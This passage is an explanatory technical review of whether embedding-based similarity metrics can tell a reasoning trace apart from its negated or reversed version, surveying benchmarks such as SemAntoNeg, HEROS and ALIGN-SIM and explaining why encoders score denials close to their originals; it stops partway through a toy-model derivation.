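# Can semantic similarity metrics detect reversed reasoning in model outputs?

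## What do similarity metrics measure, and what counts as reversed reasoning?

A semantic similarity metric compares two texts and returns a number that users interpret as how close the texts are in meaning. Most of these metrics use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Developers use the metrics to compare a language model's output with a reference, such as a correct solution, an instruction, or a source document. They also score reasoning traces, the steps a model writes before or with its answer. Reversed reasoning keeps the subject and most of the wording of its reference but asserts the opposite, either at a step or in the conclusion.

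Suppose the question is whether a water tank will be empty when an alarm rings. Below are a correct trace and two that a model might write instead.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Reference | The tank holds 40 litres. The pump removes 5 litres a minute, so emptying the tank takes 8 minutes. The alarm rings after 10 minutes, which is later. So the tank is empty when the alarm rings. |
| Reversal | The tank holds 40 litres. The pump removes 5 litres a minute, so emptying the tank takes 8 minutes. The alarm rings after 10 minutes, which is later. So the tank is not empty when the alarm rings. |
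| Paraphrase | Draining the 40 litres at 5 per minute needs 8 minutes. Nothing remains in the tank by the time the warning sounds, 2 minutes afterwards. |

The reversal adds the word "not" to the last sentence, which makes the answer wrong. The paraphrase does the same arithmetic in other words and gets the answer right. Token Jaccard measures shared wording (lexical overlap) by dividing the number of distinct words two texts share by the total number across both. The reference has 24 distinct words. The reversal contains all of them plus "not", so its overlap with the reference is 24/25, or 0.96. The paraphrase and the reference share 8 of 37 distinct words, or 0.22. A metric based only on wording would therefore rank the wrong trace far above the right one.

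### One vector per text

An encoder is a model that turns a text into one vector, called its embedding. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a vector for each token based on the tokens around it, and pools these vectors into one. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) tested three ways of pooling: averaging the token vectors, taking the largest value at each position in the vectors, and keeping only the vector of a special token at the start. It used averaging by default. Newer encoders are built from large language models. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) appends an end marker to the text and keeps the last layer's vector at that marker. This vector has between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, depending on the size of the model.

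Jina AI, a company that builds embedding models, points out that an average is the same whatever the order of its terms. Pooling by averaging therefore preserves information about word order only to the extent that the network has already encoded it in the individual token vectors.

To compare two embeddings u and v, most tools take the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

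Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors position by position, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. If the reference has the embedding (1, 2, 2) and a second text has the embedding (2, 1, 2), both vectors have length 3 and the products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. A text at (2, −2, 1) scores 0 because its vector is at a right angle to the reference. A text at (−1, −2, −2) gets the lowest possible score, −1, because its vector points in exactly the opposite direction.

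The formula compares only the directions of vectors, and an encoder need not give a sentence and its denial vectors that point in opposite directions. A text at (−1, 2, 2) differs from the reference only in the sign of one number and still scores 7/9, or 0.78.

### Matching token by token

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) keeps a vector for every token in both texts instead of pooling them, and computes the cosine between each reference token and each candidate token. The recall is the average, over the reference tokens, of each token's highest cosine with any candidate token. The precision is the same average over the candidate tokens, matched against the reference. The usual single score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the precision and R the recall.

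In the tank example, the reference has 37 words and the reversal, which adds "not", has 38. This calculation unrealistically assumes that each word is one token, that adding "not" leaves the other vectors unchanged, and that the best match for "not" scores only 0.5. Every reference word then has a perfect match, so BERTScore recall is 1. Precision is 37.5/38, or about 0.987, and F1 is about 0.993. In a real model, the vectors near "not" also shift, by an amount that has to be measured. Unlike a single-vector encoder, BERTScore keeps a separate vector for "not" until the last step, when it averages that word's match score with the others.

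Two options in BERTScore affect how to interpret its scores. Users can weight tokens by rarity, so that a word found in few reference sentences counts for more. This helps with names and technical terms, but "not" is common and would usually lose weight. Users can also rescale the score with (x − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. If b is 0.85, a raw score of 0.97 becomes 0.80. Rescaling keeps the ranking of texts the same, but a cutoff chosen on one scale does not apply to the other.

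Zhang and colleagues considered reversals when designing their metric. They objected that older metrics, which count shared sequences of a few words, barely penalise a swap of cause and effect, such as "A because B" for "B because A". They expected token vectors that depend on context to penalise such swaps more.

### How an encoder learns what is close

Encoders learn which texts belong together through contrastive training, which pulls chosen pairs of texts together and pushes others apart. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, used a loss that *Qwen3 Embedding* still employs in an extended form. Each anchor text has a positive, a partner that should lie close, at cosine s⁺, and a set of negatives at cosines s₁, s₂ and so on:

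loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ/τ)) ]

If the temperature τ, a small constant, is 0.05 and s⁺ is 0.9, a single negative on an unrelated subject, with cosine 0.3, gives a loss of practically zero, so the encoder learns almost nothing from it. A single negative with cosine 0.8 gives a loss of about 0.13. Texts like this second one, which look like the anchor but must move away from it, are called hard negatives. For some tasks, Reimers and Gurevych had earlier used a triplet loss, which requires the anchor to be closer to its positive than to its negative by a fixed margin.

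Zhang and colleagues exclude a negative from the Qwen3 loss if its cosine exceeds the positive's by more than 0.1, because they assume such a text is probably a true match with a wrong label. This precaution is sensible for search, but it could exclude the reversals that most need correcting. If a trainer supplied a paraphrase as the positive and a reversal as the negative, the reversal would be left out of the loss whenever it outscored the paraphrase by more than 0.1.

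### Reading both texts together

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) asked crowd workers to write sentences of all three kinds about photo captions. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as definitely true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possibly true and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as definitely false. The false sentence shares only "are" and "a" with the caption. An NLI contradiction can therefore look nothing like the text it contradicts, whereas reversed reasoning by definition looks much like the text it reverses.

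Whether two sentences contradict each other also depends on whether they describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues note that a report of a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts a report of a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both refer to the same boat. A trace and its reference usually address the same problem, which removes most of this ambiguity, but two sentences from different documents may not.

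NLI models are commonly cross-encoders, which read both texts together and output a judgement, so they can compare the texts word by word before anything gets compressed. But Reimers and Gurevych calculated that finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes about 50 million passes through a cross-encoder, or some 65 hours on the hardware of the time, compared with about 5 seconds using separate embeddings. Speed is therefore a strong reason to use embeddings for search, but a much weaker one for comparing one output with one reference, which takes a cross-encoder only a single pass.

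Not all cross-encoders measure the same thing. *Qwen3 Embedding* offers rerankers as well as encoders. The rerankers take an instruction and both texts in one prompt and compute a score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. By default they score relevance to a query, and a document can be highly relevant to a claim it denies.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to compare or grade texts. In *COMPASS*, Dessureault, Iliho Manzi and colleagues (2026) describe the usual setup, in which the judge receives a prompt, a system's output and a rubric, then assigns a score or chooses between two outputs. The rubric has to define "similar". *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026), a study of judges that give similarity scores, draws on the older distinction between similarity and relatedness. A sentence and its negation are about as related as two sentences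 can be, but they make opposite claims, so a judge without a definition could reasonably score them as very similar or very different.

### From a score to a verdict

A check based on a similarity score needs a threshold, and it flags any text that scores below it. Suppose a metric gives two acceptable paraphrases 0.91 and 0.84, and two reversals 0.97 and 0.88. With a threshold of 0.90, the check passes one paraphrase and one reversal. Its false positive rate, the share of acceptable texts it wrongly flags, is one half.

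AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. If paraphrases are the positive cases here, the paraphrase scores higher in only one of the four pairings (0.91 against 0.88), and the AUROC is 0.25. Guessing would give 0.5. A value below that means the ranking is inverted, and no cutoff can fix it as long as high scores count as good.

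Different metrics produce scores in different ranges, so a raw drop of 0.05 is hard to interpret. Baral (2026) uses *LexFlip*, a test set of altered legal sentences, and divides the drop that an edit causes by the gap between the metric's scores for an identical pair and an unrelated pair. If an identical pair scores 1.00, an unrelated pair 0.50 and the edited sentence 0.95, the result is 0.05 divided by 0.50, or 0.1. The result would be 1 if the edited sentence scored as low as an unrelated one.

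### Kinds of reversal

*Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) presents a typology of contradictions based on collections of real examples. Reversed reasoning is a narrower class than contradiction, because most of the wording must stay the same.

| Kind | Reference | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted negation | The valve is open. | The valve is not open. |
| Antonym | Withhold the study drug. | Administer the study drug. |
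| Swapped roles | The leak caused the fire. | The fire caused the leak. |
| Flipped comparison | Pump A is faster than pump B. | Pump B is faster than pump A. |
| Changed quantity | Give 5 mg. | Give 50 mg. |
| Weakened obligation | Staff must log each dose. | Staff should log each dose. |
| Inverted conclusion | 8 is less than 10, so the tank empties in time. | 8 is less than 10, so the tank does not empty in time. |

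The antonym pair is shortened from one in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), an audit of similarity checks in software agents. The swapped roles and the flipped comparison are a special case because both versions contain the same words in a different order, so their token Jaccard is 1. Baral, who sorts edits by legal effect rather than grammar, also includes changes in scope ("all" to "some") and time ("before" to "after"). Jina AI also includes changes in direction, as in a flight from Berlin to Amsterdam and one from Amsterdam to Berlin.

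Some of these are only loosely opposites. If staff must log a dose, they may log it, so the original still entails the sentence after "must" is changed to "may". A test for entailment in that direction alone would miss the change. Entailment fails in the reverse direction, because permission does not imply duty. The same is true of "all" and "some", as long as there is at least one case. This is a good reason to run NLI in both directions, as Baral does, and to keep the lower of the two entailment scores. A check that looks only for contradiction could also miss a weakened obligation, even if it works perfectly.

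The similarity score for an example pair can reflect more than the reversal named in its label. In Jina AI's table of failure cases, the direction pair swaps the cities but also changes "flew" to "drove". The pair under "negation" contrasts standing by a table with standing far from it, and contains no negating word.

### Where the reversal sits, and who is comparing

So far the conflict has been between an output and its reference, but an output can also conflict with itself, either between two steps or between the trace and the final answer. If the tank example said "which is earlier" instead of "which is later" and its last sentence stayed the same, the final answer would still match the reference, but the trace would no longer support it.

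*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a suite of metrics for step-by-step reasoning, scores these places separately. In one of its examples, one step has all of a reactor's graphite inside it and the next has some outside. To catch such conflicts, *ROSCOE* uses an NLI model to estimate the probability of contradiction between every pair of steps, and between every step and every sentence of the problem. It keeps the highest value, on the reasoning that a contradiction anywhere spoils the argument. Since it treats the final answer as the last step, comparing pairs of steps also covers conflicts between trace and answer.

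One of their embedding scores compares the whole trace with the whole reference and rescales the cosine to (1 + cos)/2. Another matches each step to the closest reference step, rescales each cosine in the same way and averages over the steps. If three of the four sentences about the tank match perfectly and the reversed one has a cosine of 0.90, which rescales to 0.95, the average is 0.9875. Averaging dilutes the effect of a single bad step, especially in longer traces.

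Comparisons of these kinds are already used in practice. Frias found cosine similarity being used to decide whether an answer is correct (in a LlamaIndex component with a default cutoff of 0.8), whether a rewritten instruction is still the same instruction, and whether a stored answer will do for a new question. *Accurate but Natural?* (2026) used cosine similarity to confirm that revised versions of Japanese students' English kept the students' meaning. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) compares an original instruction with one that a model has inferred, using word overlap, BERTScore, embeddings and a prompted model. In that setting, the similarity score can become part of the reward, so errors in it would carry over into training.

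*Reasoning on the Manifold* (2026), which studies models that check their own work by reconstructing it, combines similarity with a test that the numbers match and another that the final answers match. It adds these tests because an embedding may score two sentences as close when only a number differs. In the tank example, the reversal keeps every number, so it would pass the first test. The second test would catch the reversal only if it compared the whole answers, "empty" and "not empty", since a search for the word "empty" would match both.

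## How close do embeddings place a sentence and its denial?

Encoders usually place a sentence very close to its denial, and many place the denial closer than a paraphrase. How often this happens varies greatly between encoders and depends more on their training data than on their age or size. Most of the evidence concerns the word "not", which a program can insert into almost any sentence. Fewer tests cover antonyms, swapped roles and word order, and hardly any cover changed quantities.

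### Early tests

The oldest tests compared word predictions rather than sentences. They gave a masked language model, which learns by predicting hidden words, the same gap in an affirmative and a negative sentence. Ettinger (2020), in *What BERT Is Not*, used pairs such as "Most smokers find that quitting is very __" and the same sentence with "isn't". A model that takes account of the negation should fill the two gaps differently. According to *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases* (Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann, 2022), BERT, the 2018 Google model on which many encoders build, did not do so reliably. In other items the missing word was a category, such as "bird" for "robin", and negation again had little effect on BERT's predictions. Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a similar test on BERT, Transformer-XL and ELMo. All three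 models tended to predict the same word with or without the negation.

These results concern the words that outdated models predict. An encoder is trained further on pairs of sentences, which can make its vectors more or less sensitive to "not" than the underlying model, so its vectors need to be tested separately.

In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained six embedding models on 1.7 million biomedical articles. They took sentences from a benchmark of 100 pairs, which experts had rated for similarity, and wrote 13 negated pairs and 7 antonym pairs by hand. They compared these with 11 pairs that the experts had rated highly similar. In all six models, the negated pairs and the antonym pairs had a higher average cosine similarity than the highly similar pairs. With sent2vec, the averages were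 0.967 for negation, 0.983 for antonyms and 0.706 for the similar pairs. With one version of fastText, they were nearly equal, at 0.979, 0.989 and 0.971 respectively.

Blagec and colleagues did no significance test because their samples were so small. Their benchmark results still show that a metric bound to fail on reversals can score well when sentences that differ in meaning also differ in wording. Token Jaccard, which only counts shared words, correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.751. The best single model reached 0.819, a score that did not reveal its trouble with negation.

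### Choosing among altered sentences

Vahtola and colleagues built *SemAntoNeg*, a test in which matching on wording leads to the wrong answer. Each of its 3,152 items has an input sentence and three candidates, and the encoder's answer is the candidate with the highest cosine similarity to the input. For "I'm guilty", the candidates are "I'm not guilty", "I'm innocent" and "I'm not innocent". Only the last keeps the meaning, because the negation and the antonym cancel out. It also has the lowest token Jaccard similarity with the input, at 1/4, compared with 2/3 for "I'm not guilty" and 1/3 for "I'm innocent". Random guessing would get 33.3% of items right, but an encoder that matched only on wording would get almost none right.

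The 114 encoders tested scored from 0.03% to 93.6%, and those with the highest scores were trained on NLI data. Encoders trained to recognise paraphrases did surprisingly poorly for a paraphrase task, scoring from 0.03% to 79.9%. The most downloaded encoder in the Sentence-Transformers library at the time, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, scored 1.9%. Encoders that scored below chance mostly chose the candidate that differed from the input only by a "not".

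The test is narrow because every item combines "not" with an adjective, and "good" alone appears in more than 270 inputs. Some of the antonyms, from the dictionary database WordNet, are also dubious. Of the 105 items that all the best encoders got wrong, 70 use "possible" and "actual" as opposites. The top scores may therefore understate how well those encoders handle ordinary adjectives.

*HEROS*, a test set from Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), compares six kinds of edit. They took 1,000 sentences from Reddit and made six altered versions of each. Three replace a word with a synonym, an antonym or a random word, one introduces a typo, and two negate either the main verb or the word that the antonym replaces. All six versions are near-copies of the original, so word overlap alone isn't enough to rank them correctly by similarity to it. They ran 60 encoders on the set and adjusted each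 cosine for the average similarity of random sentence pairs.

| Encoder | Training data | Synonym | Antonym | Negated main verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe average | Word vectors only | 0.861 | 0.831 | 0.988 |
| MiniLM L6 | Questions and answers | 0.922 | 0.888 | 0.973 |
| MiniLM L12 v2 | Mixture of 32 datasets | 0.908 | 0.855 | 0.942 |
| SimCSE, BERT-base | No labelled pairs | 0.906 | 0.828 | 0.915 |
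| SimCSE, BERT-base | NLI pairs | 0.940 | 0.783 | 0.778 |
| ST5 xxl | Questions and answers, then NLI | 0.939 | 0.654 | 0.662 |

In the first four rows, the denial is closer to the original than a version with one word replaced by a synonym. The two SimCSE rows start from the same model, and NLI training alone reverses the order. The result for questions and answers makes sense, since a passage that denies something can still answer a question about it. NLI pairs made up only 0.24% of the mixture of 32 datasets.

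Scores on the standard similarity benchmarks did not predict how close an encoder placed a sentence and its denial. Chiang and colleagues point to two encoders with nearly the same average benchmark scores, 81.07 and 81.12. When the main verb of a sentence was negated, the similarity between the original and the negated version was 0.884 for the first encoder and 0.734 for the second.

### Negated copies against human ratings

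*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) uses human similarity ratings to gauge how close encoders place a sentence and its denial. The ratings come from the STS benchmark, which developers have long used to evaluate encoders and in which people rated the similarity of sentence pairs from 0 to 5. Cao rescaled the ratings to 0–1 and sorted the pairs into five groups by rating. A program then negated the first sentence of each pair, turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white". For each pair, Cao compared the cosine between the first sentence and its human-rated partner with the cosine between the first sentence and its negated copy. The eight main encoders are from the GTE, BGE, E5 and mxbai families and all date from 2024 or earlier.

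In the lowest group, where people had rated the partner between 0 and 0.2, the negated copy was closer in 99.27% of cases. In the second-highest group (0.6 to 0.8), it was closer in 51.57%. The partner was usually closer only in the top group, where the two sentences mean nearly the same thing. There it was closer in 77.25% of cases.

The 99.27% is the least informative of the three figures because partners in the lowest group are mostly about something else, and a person could reasonably judge a sentence to be closer to its own denial than to a sentence on another subject. The benchmark's rating guide doesn't mention negation, so it gives little guidance on how to rate a denial. It assigns 0 to texts on different topics and 0.6 to texts that are roughly equivalent but differ in something important. Cao interprets the near-tie in the 0.6 to 0.8 group to mean that the encoders implicitly rate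 a denial as roughly equivalent to the original.

The top group matters most for a check on model outputs, because such a check should accept a correct answer in different words. In that group, the denial scored at least as high as a near-equivalent in more than one case in five. Cao also reports 77.25% as the encoders' average on a separate, held-out part of the benchmark, so one of the two figures may be a copy of the other. The conclusion holds either way, because the held-out results for single encoders range from 72.6% to 83.6%.

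People rated the similarity of one benchmark pair, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", at 0.96. Cao used nine encoders to compare the first sentence with its denial and with the second sentence. Eight gave the denial the higher cosine, and the ninth gave both 0.95. With gte-base-en-v1.5, the denial scored 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82, so a threshold of 0.90 would pass the denial and flag the paraphrase.

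Cao also ran *SemAntoNeg*, so newer encoders can be compared with the ones Vahtola and colleagues tested. The scores below are for the encoders as released, before Cao re-weighted their vectors.

| Encoder | Accuracy on *SemAntoNeg* | Source |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 1.9% | Vahtola and colleagues |
| Two older encoders, average | 33.3% | Cao |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B-instruct | 55.0% | Cao |
| SFR-Embedding-2_R | 58.5% | Cao |
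| Eight newer encoders, average | 58.6% | Cao |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 81.8% | Cao |
| RoBERTa-large, NLI training | 93.6% | Vahtola and colleagues |

The rise from 33.3% to 58.6% between the two studies reflects improvement in general-purpose encoders, which started from a very low level. The lower figure covers only two encoders, all-mpnet-base-v2 and all-roberta-large-v1, both with general-purpose training. The rise doesn't show that encoders in general are getting steadily better at handling negation, because the encoder in the last row is of an older type than any in Cao's main group and still beats Cao's best LLM-based encoder by almost 12 points.

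### Antonyms, swapped roles, word order and quantities

A check could in principle search for the word that a negation adds, but other reversals leave no such marker. Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested some of these reversals in *ALIGN-SIM*, using sentence vectors from five conventional encoders and eight large language models, most of them not trained as encoders. For each sentence, they subtracted the cosine with an antonym version from the cosine with a paraphrase. The difference should be positive, but for the conventional encoders it mostly fell between −0.3 and 0, which means the antonym version was closer. The language models did no better overall, and only LLaMA-2 separated paraphrases from antonym versions to some extent.

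They repeated the comparison with scrambled sentences. When they swapped just one pair of words, the conventional encoders again mostly placed the scrambled version, rather than the paraphrase, closer to the original. LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and OLMo did better, perhaps because predicting the next word depends on the order of the words before it. However, these language models were worse than the conventional encoders at telling paraphrases from random pairs. Scrambling a sentence also usually produces nonsense, whereas reversing "The leak caused the fire" gives "The fire caused the leak", which still makes sense.

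A later study, *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025), lets us compare small edits with full paraphrases. It used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write variants of sentences built around 1,200 chosen words, then measured the average angle between the embeddings of each original and its variants. A smaller angle means a higher cosine, with 20° corresponding to 0.94 and 40° to 0.77.

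| Model | Synonym | Antonym | Negation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 18.1° | 27.2° | 38.5° | 42.6° |
| SimCSE | 9.4° | 21.0° | 26.8° | 26.2° |
| LLaMA-3 | 12.4° | 17.0° | 21.8° | 27.2° |
| OpenELM | 8.6° | 9.9° | 13.0° | 20.1° |

All seven models in the study responded to reversed meaning when the edits were small. On average, they placed the synonym closest to the original, then the antonym, then the negation. But six of them placed the paraphrase even farther away than the negation, and SimCSE placed the two at almost the same distance. A check that has to accept paraphrases would therefore also accept most denials.

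Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) tested swapped roles separately in *ALEE*. They converted English sentences into graphs of who did what to whom, made one change to each graph and generated a new sentence from it. The change was a negation, a swap of agent and patient, an antonym, or a more general word, such as "bird" for "penguin". They then took a translation of the original in another language and checked whether the encoder placed it closer to the original than to the altered sentence. Random guessing would be right half the time. The translation shares few words with either English sentence, so matching words helps the encoder much less than in the other tests.

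Negation was the easiest of the four changes to detect in all three text collections. Role swaps, antonyms and more general words were harder, and their order of difficulty varied. Average accuracy fell by 15.4% from single sentences to paragraphs in one collection and by 16.0% in another. Each altered text had only one changed sentence, whatever its length.

But the altered sentences can differ from the originals in more than the intended change. In the collection built from single sentences, the median length fell from 24 tokens to 20, so some content or detail was probably lost in the conversion through the graph. Some role swaps also produced gibberish. Both flaws should make the altered version easier to reject, so the scores may overstate the encoders' ability.

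Negation isn't always the easiest case to detect. In *HEROS*, encoders without NLI training placed antonyms farther from the original sentence than negations, as the table above shows. Which edit is easier to detect evidently depends on the encoder and on how the experimenter makes the edit, so an encoder that detects "not" may still miss an antonym, or vice versa.

Changes in quantity remain the least explored. In *ALIGN-SIM*, Mahajan and colleagues illustrate antonyms by changing "Fewer than a dozen FBI agents" to "More than a dozen", but they report no separate score for such cases. Changes from 5 mg to 50 mg, or from faster to slower, may or may not behave like antonyms, and none of the tests described here measures them separately.

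### Newer and larger encoders

Within a family, larger encoders usually do better. On *SemAntoNeg*, Cao measured 53.7% for BGE-base and 64.7% for BGE-large. In *ALEE*, Qwen3-Embedding (2025) scored 0.691 with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.752 with 4 billion and 0.801 with 8 billion. The *ALEE* scores average over all four kinds of change and over many languages with little training text, so they are not estimates for English.

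Size predicts scores much less well across model families. LaBSE, an older and far smaller encoder, scored 0.879 in *ALEE*. Its developers trained it to find translations, which is close to what *ALEE* measures, so its lead may not carry over to a check that compares two English texts. SFR-Embedding-2_R scored 23 points lower on *SemAntoNeg* than the best LLM-based encoder, though both have about 7 billion parameters.

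*HEROS* tested two families of embedding models, GTR and ST5, that both started from the language model T5. GTR trained on questions and answers. Going from its smallest to its largest version lowered the similarity between a sentence and a copy with its main verb negated only from 0.940 to 0.910, still above the 0.903 for a copy with a synonym. ST5 also trained on NLI data, and the same change in scale lowered the similarity from 0.741 to 0.662. Scale therefore helped more in the family whose training data had already taught the distinction.

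Many newer encoders also accept an instruction before the text. Michail and colleagues gave Qwen3-Embedding and multilingual E5-instruct the instruction "represent every detail of this text to avoid matching to hard negatives". E5-instruct came first in two of the three collections, while the largest Qwen3 encoder ranked sixth overall. On the written varieties of Romansh, a small Swiss language, E5-instruct scored about 0.03 higher than E5-large, which works without such instructions, but the two were trained differently, so the instruction may not be the cause. In Cao's study, only two of the four encoders that take instructions beat others of similar size. Neither study reports results for the same encoder with and without its instruction, which would measure the effect directly.

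The most recent test of English encoders is *CoverageBench-Negate*, from the paper *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A language model rewrote passages in documents so that each document supported the opposite claim, producing 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents. In one pair, a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" in the original and "often remains elevated" in the edited version. The paper compared how search systems scored the two documents for the same query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 56.0% of the pairs it retrieved, and a small Jina encoder from 2026 did so in 52.2%. The median difference between the two scores was only 0.01.

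Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that these encoders cannot reliably distinguish a document from its negation, which is a stronger conclusion than their design supports. The queries are the benchmark's original topics, and a document about white blood cells after an infection is equally relevant to that topic whether it says the count falls or stays high. Near-equal scores may therefore be correct for search. They would be a failure only if the query were a claim and the user wanted documents that supported it.

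BM25, a traditional search formula that counts matching words, scored the original higher in 68.8% of its pairs, and in 83.9% of those with the smallest edits. But BM25 has no representation of meaning, so these differences must come from changes in the words or document length. The pairs are also imperfect. Two people checked a sample of 120, and one judged 90% of the negated claims to be genuine contradictions, while the other judged 78%.

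A reversal in one passage of a document barely changes the document's similarity score against a topic. If an encoder compares an output with only a question or a subject heading, the score is therefore unlikely to show which side the output takes.

### A near-copy against a rewording

Few tests compare a reversal with a harmless edit of the same size. *HEROS* comes close, and Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) do it directly in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*. They inserted one word at random positions in Dutch and English texts, either "not" or its Dutch equivalent, or an article such as "the". For each encoder, they plotted one curve of the cosines after "not" and another for those after an article, then measured how much the curves overlapped. An overlap of 0 means complete separation, and 1 means no separation.

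The results depended heavily on the text. GroNLP, a Dutch model, had an overlap of only 0.02 on short Dutch descriptions of job skills but 0.94 on English web text. LaBSE's overlap ranged from 0.20 to 0.56 across the six collections. A metric can separate the curves without representing meaning. TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight, separated them better on the skill descriptions, with an overlap of 0.30, than fastText's trained word vectors did, at 0.67. This is probably because "not" is rarer than an article. Many of the insertions also produced ungrammatical text instead of a clear denial because they were placed at random.

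Two other models, MPNet and RobBERTa, had overlaps above 0.94 on every collection. For MPNet, inserting a single word produced some cosines close to −1. Keuren and colleagues attribute this to the shifted positions of the words. But in *HEROS*, encoders built on MPNet averaged above 0.7 for every kind of edit, so a fault in the setup seems at least as likely. These two results need checking before anyone relies on them.

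In one example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), the sentence encoder SONAR placed a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. The original sentence says that additional funding "may be available" in a given year. Its cosine similarity was 0.98 with the negated version and 0.96 with a version that says "may very well be available". One example proves little about SONAR in general, but both edits were small, so the error cannot be explained by a loose paraphrase with different vocabulary.

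Most of the other comparisons test a near-copy of a sentence against a rewording of it. Adding "not" to the polar bear sentence produces a negation that shares 7 of 8 distinct words with the original, a token Jaccard of 0.88. The paraphrase shares 5 of 10, or 0.50. Cao's top group, the biomedical pairs, *SemAntoNeg* and the antonym test in *ALIGN-SIM* have the same imbalance. *HEROS* reduces this imbalance but does not remove it. In a sentence of 14 distinct words, adding "not" leaves an overlap of 14/15, or 0.93, while replacing one word with a synonym leaves 13/15, or 0.87.

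An encoder can place a sentence closer to its denial than to its paraphrase because it gives "not" too little weight, because it places paraphrases too far apart, or both. In each case, a check that uses this ranking gives the wrong result. Accuracy figures alone don't distinguish these causes. Separating them would require testing reversals and paraphrases that have the same word overlap with the original sentence.

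## Why do opposite sentences score so high?

Encoders learn mostly from examples in which texts on the same subject count as similar, so their vectors reflect a text's subject more than its position. Cosine similarity combines everything two vectors have in common, so shared subject and wording outweigh a difference in polarity (whether a text asserts or denies something). Vectors often do encode negation, but it changes the cosine score too little to affect the ranking. Some encoders seem not to encode swapped roles at all.

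### What the training data reward

Opposites appear in similar contexts. A manual may contain "the valve is open" on one page and "the valve is closed" on the next. Older word vectors summarise which words tend to occur near a given word (Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues, 2014, *SemEval-2014 Task 1*), so "open" and "closed" end up with similar vectors. Masked language models also learn from context, and both words fit the gap in "the valve is __".

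Human similarity ratings push in the same direction. Cao sets out the scale behind the STS benchmark, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Rating | Relation between the two texts |
|---|---|
| 0 | Different topics |
| 0.2 | Same topic, but not equivalent |
| 0.4 | Not equivalent, but some details in common |
| 0.6 | Roughly equivalent, but something important differs or is missing |
| 0.8 | Mostly equivalent, with unimportant differences |
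| 1 | Completely equivalent |

None of the rating scale's levels describes opposites. A rater who follows the scale cannot give the pair "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" a 0, because both sentences are about the colour of the horse. The rater could defend a 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6.

The SICK dataset shows how people judge such pairs. Marelli and colleagues took captions of photos and videos and altered each one in up to three ways. One version had a similar meaning, one contradicted the caption or contrasted strongly with it, and one used mostly the same words to mean something else. They combined the sentences into about 10,000 pairs. Ten people rated how related the sentences in each pair were, from 1 to 5, and a majority vote decided each pair's NLI label. The table below combines the training and test halves of the dataset.

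| Label | Pairs | Rated 1–2 | Rated 2–3 | Rated 3–4 | Rated 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 1,424 | 0% | 8% | 70% | 22% |
| Neutral | 5,595 | 16% | 22% | 49% | 12% |
| Entailment | 2,821 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 95% |

When asked how related two sentences were, people rated 92% of the contradictory pairs at 3 or above, compared with 61% of the neutral pairs. One pair, rated 3.6, consists of "The young boys are playing outdoors and the man is smiling nearby" and a sentence that denies both halves of it. An encoder that gives a denial a high score therefore roughly matches human ratings of relatedness.

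But SICK's ratings don't explain why so many encoders score a denial above a paraphrase. If we draw one entailing pair and one contradictory pair from SICK at random, the entailing pair falls in a higher rating range 75% of the time, the same range 24% of the time and a lower one 1% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of about 0.87. An encoder that reproduced these ratings perfectly would usually score the paraphrase above the denial, at least for paraphrases as close as SICK's.

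Shared wording helps explain the rest. Marelli and colleagues tested a baseline that only measures word overlap. It correlated with the relatedness ratings at 0.63, but it predicted the entailment labels correctly only 56.2% of the time, slightly less often than always answering "neutral" (56.7%). A model can therefore use shared wording as a shortcut to predict relatedness, even though word overlap barely helps to determine whether two sentences agree. The signs of disagreement were concentrated in a few words. One team detected 86.4% of the contradictions by looking only for negative words, although Marelli and colleagues warn that this worked only because of how they had written the sentences.

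### How shared content outweighs a reversal

A toy model shows how an encoder can capture a reversal and still give the reversed sentence a higher similarity score than a paraphrase. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and is the sum of three perpendicular parts, with length t for topic, r for wording and p for polarity. Then t² + r² + p² = 1, and the cosine between two embeddings is the sum of the dot products of their matching parts.

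A reversal in the same wording keeps the topic and wording parts and flips the sign of the polarity part:

cos(reference, reversal) = t² + r² − p² = 1 − 2p²

A paraphrase in wholly new wording keeps the topic and polarity parts, but its wording part is at a right angle to the original's and contributes nothing:

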